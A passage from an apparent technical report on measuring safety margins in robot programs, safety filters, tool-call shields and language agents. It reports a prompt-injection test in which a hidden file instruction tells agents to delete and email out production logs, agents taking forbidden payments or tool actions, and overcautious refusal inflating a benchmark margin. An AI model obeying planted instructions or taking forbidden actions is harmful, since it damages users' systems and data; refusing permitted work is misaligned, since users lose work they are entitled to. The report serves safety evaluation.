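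Even so, 23 of the 41 failures came from programs above the line, which an evaluator who inspected only the low-margin programs would have missed.

Part of the margins' predictive power comes from task difficulty. A long task takes more steps and gives the robot more chances to fail, so margins can predict failure just by separating long tasks from short ones. The 80 tasks are in four suites, one made up of long tasks. When the study compared programs only within the same suite, the AUC fell to 0.689, a loss of nearly a third of its advantage over guessing.

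*ChunkTrust* (2026) gives a similar warning about two other risk scores for a robot policy. The policy failed in 50% of episodes when both scores were low and in 97% when both were high. The paper cautions that these figures pool episodes across tasks, so they do not show that the scores are related to failure within a task, independent of its difficulty.

Duan and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other benchmarks.

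| Benchmark | Perfect programs | AUC (95% interval) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | 72 | 0.774 (0.63 to 0.89) | 2.97 |
| LIBERO-90 | 90 | 0.697 (0.567 to 0.811) | 3.67 |
| Robosuite | 6 | 0.750 (0.200 to 1.000) | not reported |

The LIBERO-90 result is a replication, though a weaker one. The Robosuite result is almost uninformative because six programs give at most nine pairs to compare, so its interval runs from much worse than guessing to perfect prediction.

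All these figures compare programs written for different tasks. An evaluator choosing between two safeguards needs to compare them on the same task, and the study's repairs come closer to that comparison.

### Repairs that raised the margin

The MARGIN agent receives a program, its practice runs and an instruction to make the slowest scenes faster. It might merge several movements into one, remove unneeded waypoints or simplify the wrist rotation. It keeps a new version only if that version still succeeds on all 15 practice scenes and raises the minimum margin by at least 0.02, or 20 steps.

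In the first round, the agent repaired the 15 programs with margins below 0.25. The second round added 22 programs with margins below 0.5. The agent repaired each program twice, independently, and the original and repaired versions ran on the same 50 new scenes per task. The table gives each result before and after repair. The second round's overall column includes the first 15 tasks again, on different scenes.

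| | Round one, 15 tasks | Round two, all 37 tasks | Round two, 22 added tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 776 → 693 | 648 → 550 | 562 → 455 |
| Failures after 950 steps or more | 3.3% → 0.8% | 0.8% → 0.1% | 0.4% → 0.1% |
| Other failures ("incomplete") | 2.7% → 4.4% | 1.7% → 2.1% | 1.3% → 1.6% |
| Change in failure rate, percentage points | −0.80 (−3.27 to +0.87) | −0.22 (−0.92 to +0.30) | +0.05 (−0.91 to +0.86) |

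The repairs cut the average number of steps by 10.7% in the first round and by about 15% in the second, and 72 of the 74 repaired programs were faster on new scenes. Their effect on failures is uncertain because all three intervals for the failure rate include zero. Across all 80 tasks, the success rate was 98.2% with or without the repairs.

In the first round, failures near the step limit fell by 2.5 percentage points. Incomplete runs, which ended before the limit with the task unfinished, rose by 1.7 points and offset about two-thirds of that gain. This rise, from 20 of 750 runs before the repairs to 66 of 1,500 after, is uncertain. Its p-value would be about 0.04 if the runs were independent, but they are not.

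Some of these may be old failures that now fall into a different category. A program that used to run out of time on a hard scene might now finish its commands in time but still leave the mug off the plate. Others may be new, for example if the agent removed a detour that had helped the robot approach an object safely. Either way, an evaluator who tracked only the failures near the limit would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

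If larger margins had given the first 15 programs the same failure rate as the high-margin programs, their rate would have dropped four percentage points, from 6% to 2%. That drop is outside the interval. It is a lot to expect, though, because a repair had to raise the margin by only 0.02 and the average run became only 83 steps shorter. Many repaired programs probably still had small margins.

The 22 added programs had the largest cut in steps, 18.5%, but no measurable change in failures. They failed in only 1.6% of runs to begin with, and rarely near the step limit, so faster execution could prevent few failures.

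The original margins still predicted failures on the second round's scenes. The unrepaired versions of the first 15 programs failed in about 3.8% of runs (calculated by subtraction from the study's totals), compared with 1.6% for the 22 programs with larger margins. The margin was useful for finding fragile programs, even though increasing it had no clear effect on how often they failed.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor target

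Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of several ways this can happen. In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but the measure does not cause the goal, so changing the measure may not affect the goal.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so longer answers may be better on average, but selecting for length makes answers longer without making them better.

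Something similar could explain the repairs. Duan and colleagues note that retries, repeated grasps and detours all reduce the time left. An unreliable grasp could cause both the retries and the eventual failures, and the small margin would then be a symptom of the unreliable grasp. Removing waypoints would save time but would not make the grasp more reliable. This explanation fits the pattern in the table, but the study does not test it directly.

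Failures at the step limit are different because lack of time causes them directly. A program with 10 steps to spare will fail on any scene that needs 11 more. The repairs reduced these failures by about three-quarters in the first round. When Duan and colleagues replayed episodes, 25 of the 34 scenes that succeeded because of a repair had previously failed this way. But only a little over half of the original failures in the first round were near the limit, as were about a third of the original failures across all 37 tasks in the second round.

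Other robot systems can fail mainly for reasons unrelated to the time limit. *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that slipping grasps were the main cause of the remaining failures of its robot-programming agent. A slip followed by a successful retry uses extra steps, so it lowers the time margin and gives some warning of later failures. But a slip that drops the object out of reach can end the task even if no earlier successful run was slow. A margin based on the firmness of the grasp would measure that risk better.

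A margin's record of predicting failures therefore applies to candidates that nobody has tuned to improve that margin. If a developer has adjusted one safeguard until its margins look good, the evaluator needs new evidence that those margins still correspond to fewer failures.

### Running the old and new programs on the same scenes

Duan and colleagues also tested a more direct check on the repairs. Every repaired program had a perfect practice score, so the practice scenes could not reveal new failures caused by the repair. They ran the original and repaired versions on the same 20 additional scenes. A regression is a scene where the original succeeds and the repaired version fails, and a recovery is the reverse. The rule is to keep the repair if there are at least as many recoveries as regressions, and otherwise to go back to the original.

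Probing one repair takes 40 runs, 20 for each version. To save runs, one variant probes a repair only if an alarm goes off. The alarm compares the two versions on the practice scenes and checks for changes such as a different gripper opening, objects released from a different height, or more failed tool calls. It went off for 26 of the 74 repairs. Another variant probes 26 repairs chosen at random.

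The table gives the results on 3,700 later runs, with counts calculated from the study's percentages.

| Repairs probed | Extra runs | Regressions | Recoveries | Change in regression rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, accept all | 0 | 25 | 33 | – |
| The 26 with alarms | 1,040 | 20 | 31 | −0.14 (−0.27 to −0.03) |
| 26 chosen at random | 1,040 | 22 | 32 | −0.09 (−0.18 to −0.01) |
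| All 74 | 2,960 | 16 | 30 | −0.24 (−0.51 to −0.03) |

Probing all 74 repairs prevented nine regressions but lost three recoveries, a net gain of six successful runs in 3,700. The programs kept almost all of their extra speed. The gain is small given that probing took 2,960 extra runs, but it did improve task success, which larger margins had not clearly done.

The alarm led to only two fewer regressions than random choice, so most of the benefit seems to come from simply running the extra tests. Duan and colleagues also asked a vision-language model to judge the repairs from images. Following its judgments left 22 regressions and 29 recoveries, slightly worse overall than accepting every repair.

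Like any count of outcomes, the probe is best at catching repairs that do substantial damage. If a repair introduces a failure on 1% of scenes, a test on 20 scenes has only an 18% chance of catching it.

More detailed scoring can reduce the number of runs needed to compare two robot policies. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) gives partial credit for finished subtasks and stops testing as soon as the difference between the policies is clear. In one simulated comparison, this avoided nearly 1,400 of the 2,000 runs allowed. Such a test can show which policy makes more progress, but, like a comparison of time margins, it does not establish which has fewer rare failures.

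### From task failure to harm

A robot can complete its task and still do damage. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked successful and failed runs for problems such as excessive contact force, disturbed objects and self-collisions. Fifteen policies had average success rates above 90% on a set of tabletop tasks, yet they broke at least one safety rule in 18% to 28% of runs. Ranking by success also gave a different order from ranking by safety. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than OpenVLA-7B but stayed within the safety rules less often, in 72.0% of runs versus 77.4%.

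Task failure and harm are still related. *SafeManip* (2026) counted safety violations per situation in which one could occur. In every policy and benchmark it tested, this rate was about 1.7 to 7 times as high in failed runs as in successful ones. A margin that predicts task failure may therefore help predict harm as well. But successful runs also contained violations, and the time left at the end of a run is a poor guide to them. A program could even save steps by cutting a detour that had kept the arm away from other objects. Duan and colleagues did not measure contact or clearance.

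The results support the idea that the smallest margin from a few clean runs can help predict later failures. The threefold difference in risk does not apply to other agents or harms, because it depends on how often these robots failed for lack of time. An evaluator can easily repeat the test by recording margins on one set of runs, fixing the ranking, and then counting incidents on a larger set that nobody used for tuning. This works only where incidents are common enough to count, so for very rare harms the evaluator would have to check the margin against a milder or more frequent version of the same failure.

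To study harm directly, an evaluator should measure the margin as the distance from the harmful event. The safety rules used by Fan and colleagues already produce such numbers. Their limit for contact force is 200 newtons, so a run whose hardest contact reached 150 newtons has a margin of 50 newtons. But their severity score measures only how far a run goes past a limit, so it can't distinguish between two policies whose runs all stay within the limits. An evaluator would need to keep the positive margins and compare the smallest ones.

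## Safety filters that all record no failures

A safety filter checks every action a controller proposes before the machine carries it out. It predicts where the action would lead, and if the machine would end up too close to danger, it substitutes the most similar action that keeps enough distance. Good filters may all have no collisions, so an evaluator has to compare them on something other than collision counts.

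### The barrier function

A barrier function expresses the distance from danger as a number h, which is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. It is therefore a margin that the evaluator can read at every step. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, simulated a wheeled robot crossing a maze of walls and cones. With distances in metres, their barrier function is

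h = gap − 0.15 − v²/2.4

The gap is the free space around a point 0.15 metres ahead of the robot's centre, minus the radius of the robot's body. The last term is the distance the robot needs to brake from speed v. With a gap of 0.50 metres and a speed of 0.6 metres per second, h is 0.50 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.20 metres.

The filter also limits how fast h can fall, so that the robot slows down as it nears an obstacle. In the maze, h may lose at most a quarter of its value in each 0.2-second step, so if h is 0.20, it must be at least 0.15 one step later. A barrier violation is a step that breaks this rule. A drop from 0.20 to 0.14 is a violation, even though the robot is still well inside the safe region.

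The filter's predictions are slightly wrong, because a random disturbance moves the robot by up to 1 cm at every step. To allow for this, the filter subtracts a buffer c from the predicted value:

predicted h − c ≥ 0.75 × current h

With a buffer of 1 cm, the robot at 0.20 needs a predicted value of at least 0.16. That buffer is always large enough, because no disturbance is larger, but it makes the robot slower than it usually needs to be. Trakas and colleagues try to shrink the buffer while the robot drives. At each step they measure how far h fell short of its predicted value and record an exceedance when the shortfall is larger than the buffer.

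### Certifying a smaller buffer with e-values

The filter can use a smaller buffer only after there is enough evidence that exceedances are rare. An ordinary statistical test fixes the number of observations in advance, and checking the result after every step would raise its error rate. An e-value is a measure of evidence that can be checked after every step. It is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true, so a large value is unlikely unless the hypothesis is false.

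Suppose the hypothesis is that a buffer is too small, meaning that every step has at least a 10% chance of an exceedance. In an example from Trakas and colleagues, the evidence starts at 1. Each step without an exceedance multiplies it by 1.05, and each exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. If the chance is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

and if the chance is higher, the average is below 1. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the evidence ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. The filter can therefore reject the hypothesis with 95% confidence as soon as the evidence reaches 20, which takes 62 steps without an exceedance. Each exceedance costs about twelve more clean steps.

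The multipliers work like stakes in a bet against the hypothesis. The largest permitted stake would multiply the evidence by 1.11 after a clean step and by zero after an exceedance. With that stake, the test would need only 29 clean steps, the same number as the zero-count bound, but a single exceedance would end it. Trakas and colleagues average the evidence from several stakes so that the result depends less on any one choice.

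Testing the seven candidate buffers, from 3 to 9 mm, at the same time does not raise the chance of error, because any shortfall that exceeds a larger buffer also exceeds a smaller one.

A certificate shows only that the exceedance risk was below a limit at some point during the test. The robot may have moved somewhere riskier since then, so the method adds to that limit an upper bound on how much the risk can have grown. The filter uses the smallest buffer for which this total is within 30%, and goes back to 1 cm if there is none. New tests start at regular intervals to keep the evidence recent.

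The resulting guarantee is that, with a chosen confidence, the exceedance risk stays at or below 30% at every step. This only weakly limits the chance of harm. Trakas and colleagues give a formula that converts the guarantee into a bound on the probability of leaving the safe region. With 80% confidence, as in the comparison below, that bound reaches 100% after 12 steps, or 2.4 seconds, though the robot's actual record was far better.

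### Buffers, mission times and barrier violations

Trakas and colleagues ran 200 simulated missions for each filter. They counted a mission as a failure if the exceedance risk of the buffer in use ever went above 30%. They could check this because they had programmed the disturbances. Every certified filter had zero failures, which puts an upper bound of 1.5% on each one's failure rate. There were also no collisions in the missions that used certified filters.

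The certified filters differ only in how tightly they bound the growth in risk, with V-U using the loosest bound and V-C the tightest. The table compares them with fixed buffers and with quantile tracking, an uncertified method that targets an exceedance rate of 30% averaged over time. The last column shows the highest exceedance risk in each mission, averaged across missions.

| Filter | Average buffer | Mission time | Steps with a barrier violation | Peak exceedance risk |
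|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.2 s | 55.7% | – |
| Fixed, no buffer | 0 mm | 48.7 s | 24.9% | 67% |
| Quantile tracking | 5.0 mm | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 34% |
| Certified, V-C | 5.2 mm | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 20% |
| Certified, V-L | 6.2 mm | 51.9 s | 4.8% | 17% |
| Certified, V-U | 9.7 mm | 54.4 s | 0.1% | 11% |
| Fixed, full buffer | 10 mm | 54.4 s | 0.0% | 0% |

The filters with the shortest missions violate the barrier rule most often, so no filter in the table is best overall. V-C saves 3.1 seconds per mission compared with the full buffer, but it violates the rule on 7.4% of steps. Whether the time saved justifies the violations depends on how much a violation matters.

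V-C and quantile tracking are almost equal on buffer size, mission time and violations. But the exceedance risk passed 30% at some point in 65.5% of missions with quantile tracking and in none with V-C.

Collision counts could not rank the filters in the maze, because even the unfiltered robot had no collisions. A collision ends a mission, and an unfinished mission counts as 120 seconds, so a single collision would have made the robot's mission times vary widely. They averaged 42.2 seconds with a standard deviation of only 0.1. In a second test, a corridor lined with cones, the unfiltered robot hit something on every mission and the certified filters never did. The corridor test therefore shows that filtering prevents collisions, but not which filter prevents them best.

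### A buffer is not an observed margin

Trakas and colleagues call their buffer a "robustness margin", but it differs from the margin of a run. The filter applies the buffer before the robot moves, while the margin is how close the robot came to harm. For the invoice-paying agent, a filter with a $2,000 buffer would block any payment that would bring the total within $2,000 of the cap. If the agent never comes within $5,000 of the cap, its margin is at least $5,000, and doubling the buffer would not change the run.

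A larger buffer does increase the distance when the robot presses against the filter's limit. If a robot drives straight at a wall with no disturbance, h settles at four times the buffer, because the quarter of h that may be lost then equals the buffer that the filter adds back. h therefore settles at 4 cm with the full buffer and at about 2 cm with V-C's average buffer.

The effect can disappear when the robot is far from obstacles, because the filter does nothing there, and it can reverse when avoiding one obstacle brings the robot closer to another. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) shows three simulated runs in which a pedestrian crosses a robot's path. In two of them, the filter's evasive corrections pushed the robot into a wall.

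Among the filters with no failures, Trakas and colleagues rank V-C first and the full buffer last, because certification is meant to find out when a smaller buffer is enough. An evaluator who mistook buffer size for safety margin would reverse that ranking. V-C's small buffer is an efficiency gain, and the evaluator has to measure separately whether it brought the robot closer to harm.

The average buffer also depends on the test's settings. When Trakas and colleagues tightened the certification limit from 25% to 20% and kept the overall limit at 30%, V-C's average buffer grew from 5.2 to 6.1 mm and V-U's shrank from 9.7 to 8.2 mm. The stricter limit makes certificates harder to obtain but leaves more room for the risk to grow afterwards, and V-U had too little room under the 25% limit.

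The smallest value of h in each mission would be a real safety margin. Trakas and colleagues define this statistic, but their comparison tables report buffers and violations instead. With these values, an evaluator could compare the filters' minimum and tail margins directly.

### Exceeding a margin without causing harm

An exceedance leads to a collision only if several other things also go wrong. An exceedance means that h fell short of its prediction by more than the buffer. This causes a barrier violation only if the filter had little room to spare. A barrier violation takes the robot out of the safe region only if h was already close to zero. Even when h is zero, a robot heading straight for a wall still has 30 cm plus its braking distance between its body and the wall.

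In one mission that Trakas and colleagues plot, the shortfall exceeded the buffer on 12.2% of steps. Across the 200 missions with the same filter and settings, the robot violated the barrier on 5.0% of steps but never hit anything.

The pedestrian tests show when exceedances do become harmful. The robot forecasts where the pedestrian will walk, and its filter adds a buffer for forecast error. Moroncelli and Roveda set that buffer from recorded walks in two ways. The first covers 99% of forecasts at each step. The second is stricter. It uses the largest error in each walk, scaled to the difficulty of the forecast, and covers every step in 95% of walks.

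When the robot had no certified action left, it could perform a braking manoeuvre that the filter had checked earlier. The tests included 7,500 runs of this kind with each buffer, across five controllers. With the per-step buffer, 48 contacts happened during braking steps that the filter had checked. The simulated robot moved exactly as predicted, so the forecast error must have exceeded the buffer each time. No such contacts happened with the stricter buffer.

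The stricter buffer still left 50 contacts, all after the robot had stopped and the pedestrian had walked into it. Instead of braking, the filter could adjust an action as well as possible and use it even if it failed the safety check. For the plain filter with the stricter buffer, switching from adjusted actions to braking raised task success from 61% to 76%, but it also raised contacts from 0.9% to 2.0% of runs. An evaluator who counts every contact would prefer the adjusted actions, while one who excludes contacts with a stationary robot would prefer braking.

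Because exceedances are common, an evaluator can use them to compare how well two methods predict the same disturbances. The buffers must be equal, since a larger buffer is exceeded less often however good the predictions are. In the maze, an exceedance in open space counts the same as one beside a wall, so to rank filters by danger, the evaluator should record how small h became after each exceedance.

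### When every filter obeys the rule

Moroncelli and Roveda also tested a robot when a forbidden zone sometimes blocked its usual route. Its controller was a diffusion policy, which learns from demonstrations and generates short sequences of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Such a policy can generate many different sequences for the same situation.

An ordinary filter edits a single proposal. CAST draws eight proposals, discards those that fail the barrier check, and runs the one that a learned model rates most likely to complete the task. A variant, CAST-V, also simulates the next eight decisions to check that the policy will still have safe proposals available. "Select, then filter" picks the highest-rated proposal and then edits it. Each method ran 1,500 times.

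| Method | Entered the zone | Stalled | Completed the task safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50.3% | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary filter | 0.0% | 20.5% | 72.1% |
| CAST | 0.0% | 14.7% | 80.9% |
| Select, then filter | 0.0% | 11.3% | 86.0% |
| CAST-V | 0.0% | 0.4% | 99.3% |

The robot never entered the zone under any method with a safety check, so these methods differ only in how often the robot completed the task. The ordinary filter and CAST often let the robot start down the blocked route, where the only safe action left was to brake.

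Stalling gave some warning of harm in this case, though a stall is not itself harm. Moroncelli and Roveda repeated the test with motors 30% weaker than the filter's model assumed. With the worst of the three policies they had trained, CAST violated the rule in 38% of runs and CAST-V in 6.4%. A version of CAST-V that learned from logs instead of simulating ahead violated it in 1.6%. A likely reason is that a robot that keeps driving towards a dead end depends on braking at the last moment, and weaker motors brake less.

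The warning was incomplete, because the log-trained version completed fewer tasks than CAST-V in the original test (95% compared with 99%) but was safer with weak motors. Still, deliberately making the model inaccurate revealed differences between methods that had all recorded zero failures, without requiring any rare events.

The probability that a proposal leaves the policy with safe options could also serve as a margin, but it would produce few near misses. Only 5% of the 140,200 approved proposals that Moroncelli and Roveda examined had a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all the others were either clearly fine or clearly headed for a dead end.

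### A certificate checked against the true risk

Filters can also protect software agents. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes a shield that blocks certain tool calls depending on a few yes-or-no facts about the situation, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. The agent can always halt and hand control to a person.

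The shield comes with a certified upper bound on the probability of irreversible harm during one task, for any agent that uses it. To compute the bound, a program counts how often each action led to each outcome in past logs. It then works backwards from the last step, assuming that the agent always picks the most dangerous permitted action and that the outcome probabilities are the worst ones reasonably close to the observed frequencies. If an action has too little data, the program assumes that the action always leads to its worst possible outcome.

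Baheri and Wei tested this on a grid of 49 squares with a block of nine unsafe squares in the middle. They knew the exact chance that each move would slip, so they could calculate the true worst-case risk. They generated 100 sets of logs at each of two sizes and built a new shield from each set, aiming for a risk of at most 10%.

| Logged episodes | Average certified bound | Average true worst-case risk |
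|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| 12,000 | 7.4% | 0.8% |

The true risk was below the bound in all 100 sets at both sizes, but the bounds were loose. They were about 38 times the true risk with 2,500 episodes and about nine times with 12,000.

The bounds also rank the shields wrongly. Shields built from more data have a slightly lower bound than those built from less, but their true risk is four times as high. The program stops forbidding actions once the bound drops below 10%, so the bound ends up just under 10% however much data there is. With more data, the program reaches that target after forbidding fewer actions, which makes the shield riskier.

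An evaluator comparing two shields by their bounds should compute both bounds from the same large set of logs. Baheri and Wei computed the bound for a single shield with a true risk of 0.9%. It was 18.9% with 3,000 episodes, 7.2% with 12,000 and 2.3% with 120,000. Even the last bound was more than twice the true risk, so a small difference between two shields' bounds would be weak evidence that one is safer.

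Counting incidents could have missed the risk of that shield. In 40,000 runs each, a competent agent and a random one had an incident rate of 0.0%, while an agent designed to do as much harm as the shield allowed had a rate of 1.0%.

### Hazards that never appear in the logs

In a simulated file system, Baheri and Wei built five shields from the same 4,000 logged episodes, in which the agent never took either of the two routes to harm. A competent agent completed 99% of its tasks with every shield. But two of the shields treated actions missing from the logs as harmless. Both had a certified risk of zero, yet an agent trying to cause harm always succeeded against them.

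The robust shield treated the missing actions as potentially harmful and stopped that agent every time, while forbidding only 4.2% of the possible combinations of situation and action. A simple rule that forbade anything seen fewer than ten times was equally safe but forbade 80.2% of them.

Baheri and Wei then put the robust shield in front of seven agents, one scripted and six based on Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models. In some runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. With the shield, none of the agents caused harm in 150 runs each, so the incident count could not distinguish them, but the number of calls that the shield blocked could. Baheri and Wei also report how often five of the agents caused harm without the shield.

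| Agent | Blocked calls per 100 executed, with the shield | Harmful runs without the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 1 | 6.1 | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 0 | 6.5 | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, temperature 0 | 42.0 | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature 0 | 43.4 | 78.7% |

Both columns rank the agents in the same order, except for the two 7B agents, which are nearly equal. Five agents are a small sample, and blocked calls are a rough measure because an agent that repeats a forbidden request adds several to the count. Blocked calls also rank only the agents, not the shields, because a stricter shield would block more calls from the same agent.

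## Tool-using language agents: how much evidence must be missing before an unsafe action

An evaluator can measure how far a robot is from a wall, but a language agent that sends payments or deletes files has no comparable distance from harm, so the evaluator has to construct a margin. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hides relevant facts from an agent and counts how many must be missing before the agent takes a forbidden action.

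In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents that could not see the facts needed to apply an organisation's policies violated those policies in 286 of 300 risky cases. Adding the policies to the agents' instructions without supplying the missing facts reduced the number of violations to 122.

### Paired worlds and critical facts

The benchmark has 300 tasks in six areas, including finance, travel and cloud operations. Each task has two versions, or worlds, with the same request and the same tools. The requested action is forbidden in the unsafe world and allowed in the safe one. In one task, a user asks the agent to pay a supplier $42,800. The manager who approved the payment may authorise up to $30,000 in the unsafe world and $50,000 in the safe one. An agent that always pays or always refuses therefore fails in one of the two worlds.

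A critical fact is one that the safety rule depends on, and each task has two to seven of them. Zhang and colleagues hide a fact by deleting it from every tool response, so the agent cannot recover it by looking again. Everything the agent still sees is true. The tools do not block forbidden actions, so an unsafe decision leads to an unsafe action that the evaluator can record.

### The Safety Boundary Margin, worked by hand

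For each task, Zhang and colleagues first test the agent in the unsafe world with all the facts available. They then hide one critical fact at a time, then every pair, and so on, until the agent acts unsafely or they have tried every combination. The number of facts hidden at the first unsafe action is m. If the agent already acts unsafely with full evidence, m is 0. If it never acts unsafely, they set m to c + 1, where c is the number of critical facts. The Safety Boundary Margin is the average over the 300 tasks:

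SBM = (1/300) × sum of m/(c + 1)

The payment task has two critical facts, the amount and the manager's limit, so c is 2 and there are four tests.

| First unsafe payment | m | Score, m/3 |
|---|---|---|
| With both facts visible | 0 | 0 |
| With the amount or the limit hidden | 1 | 0.33 |
| Only with both hidden | 2 | 0.67 |
| Never | 3 | 1 |

GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both referred the payment to a person when they had all the information and when only the limit was missing. So neither can score 0, but their scores depend on what they do when only the amount is missing and when both facts are missing.

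### Does the margin change the ranking?

The table gives the results for ten models, ordered by margin. A task counts as unsafe with facts missing if the agent acted unsafely in at least one such test.

| Model | Margin (SBM) | Unsafe with facts missing | Unsafe with full evidence | Permitted tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 84.8% | 21.0% | 3.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 75.4% | 33.3% | 5.3% | 57.0% |
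| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 68.4% | 45.7% | 4.0% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.1% | 53.7% | 12.0% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.6% | 65.0% | 13.7% | 70.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Flash | 31.9% | 86.0% | 28.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 19.7% | 88.3% | 62.7% | 89.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 19.3% | 88.0% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 14.0% | 88.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.8% | 97.3% | 77.3% | 92.0% |

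Ranking the models by margin gives almost the same order as ranking them by their unsafe-action rate when facts are missing. Only Gemma and MiMo-V2.5-Pro swap places, and their unsafe-action counts differ by one task.

The agreement is so close because the number of missing facts adds little information. On tasks that a model failed only after losing evidence, every model's average score was between 0.28 and 0.35. Replacing every score on those tasks with one-third changes each model's margin by at most about 1.1 percentage points. The margin therefore mostly reflects how many tasks the agent failed with full evidence, how many it failed only with facts missing, and how many it never failed.

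The margin is more useful when compared with unsafe actions under full evidence, which are rare for the best models. With full evidence, GPT-6-Luna acted unsafely on 9 tasks and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 12, a difference that could easily be chance. With facts missing, GPT-6-Luna failed on 56 further tasks and DeepSeek on 127, which revealed a difference that the full-evidence counts could not. But DeepSeek had fewer full-evidence failures than Claude-Haiku-5.5 (12 against 16) and a smaller margin, and the counts are too small to show whether the ranking by failures or the ranking by margin is right.

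Some of the agreement is automatic, because a task that a model fails with full evidence counts as a zero in its average margin. Without those tasks, the five models with the lowest full-evidence failure rates still have the five highest average margins, from 0.61 to 0.87, but the two rankings no longer agree for the other five. GLM-4.7-Flash has the highest margin of those five (0.58) despite having the second-highest full-evidence failure rate. Only 73 of its 300 tasks remain, and they may be unusually easy or ones on which it seldom gets as far as acting.

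An agent can also have a high margin because it is generally reluctant to act, and one that refuses everything scores 100%. GPT-6-Luna completed only 51% of permitted tasks when it had full evidence and 23% when critical facts were missing, so some of its margin probably comes from caution that users would find unhelpful.

### One run per omission

Zhang and colleagues ran each test once, at temperature zero. This setting is meant to make a model choose its most likely output every time, but runs still differ. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 problems. At temperature zero, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of them, depending on the run. For another agent at temperature one, they estimate that at least one of five attempts succeeds on 52.9% of problems and all five succeed on 15.5%. By that estimate,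 some attempts succeed and others fail on about 37% of problems, so a single attempt could give either result.

The payment task has the same problem. When the limit is hidden, the safe and unsafe worlds look identical to the agent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still paid in the safe world and referred the payment to a person in the unsafe one. Another run in the unsafe world might well have made the forbidden payment, which would have fixed its score at 0.33.

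Taking the minimum over single runs makes an agent look safer than it is. Suppose a task has three critical facts, and hiding any one of them causes an unsafe action 20% of the time. The agent passes all three single-fact tests with probability 0.8³, or 51%. If hiding two or all three facts also causes an unsafe action 20% of the time, and the agent is always safe with full evidence, it passes all seven tests 21% of the time and the task scores 1. The average score is 0.50. With enough repeated runs, the score would be 0.25, because one missing fact is enough to cause an unsafe action.

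Averaging over 300 tasks reduces the noise but not this bias, because the error goes in the same direction on every task. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), success rates over three complete reruns had standard deviations of only 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points for the two models tested, and the models ranked in the same order each time. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) also found stable averages, but with large variation on individual tasks. This stability is more reassuring for a success rate than for an average of minimums, which can be stable and still too high.

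The bias also depends on how many critical facts a task has. A task with two critical facts has three tests with evidence missing, and a model with the same 20% failure rate would act safely in all three 51% of the time. With seven critical facts there are 127 such tests, and the model would almost never act safely in all of them. The comparison between models is fairer because they all face the same tasks, but tasks with few critical facts are the most likely to get undeserved full marks.

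More repetition alone would not solve this, because with enough runs even a one-in-a-million failure under full evidence would reduce the score to zero. An evaluator could instead define m as the smallest omission that causes an unsafe action at least 5% of the time. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes 59 runs without an unsafe action per omission, or about 55,700 runs for the benchmark's 944 single-fact omissions. Measuring the share of single-fact omissions that led to an unsafe action needs fewer runs. One run of each omission gives an unbiased estimate, because the share is an average and not a minimum.

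### The score for tasks without a failure

The value c + 1 is a convention. When the agent never acts unsafely on a task, there is no observed boundary, so the evaluator has to choose a number for it, and that choice can determine a ranking.

In a hypothetical set of ten tasks with three critical facts each, agent X acts unsafely on four tasks with full evidence and never on the other six. Agent Y acts unsafely on all ten once two facts are missing. The benchmark counts each task without an unsafe action as 4 out of 4, so X scores 0.60 and Y scores 0.50, even though X acts unsafely on 40% of tasks when nothing is missing. If those tasks counted as 3 out of 4, X would score 0.45, below Y.

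In the published results, 92% of GPT-6-Luna's margin comes from tasks with no failure. If those tasks were scored 0.75 instead of 1, its margin would fall from 84.8% to about 65%, while Qwen3-14B's would fall only from 7.8% to 7.3%. The order of the models is still fairly robust, since for any score between 0.5 and 1, only Gemma and MiMo-V2.5-Pro could change places, at about 0.8. An evaluator can avoid this dependence on the assigned score by separately reporting the number of tasks with failures under full evidence, failures only with facts missing, and no failure, as Zhang and colleagues also do.

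The scores between 0 and 1 are also set by convention. Suppose each of three facts independently goes missing in 1% of real runs. At least one is then missing in about 3% of runs, and at least two in about 0.03%. An agent that always fails when at least one fact is missing would cause about 100 times as much harm as one that fails only when at least two are missing, but their scores are 0.25 and 0.50.

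### Letting the agent look up missing facts

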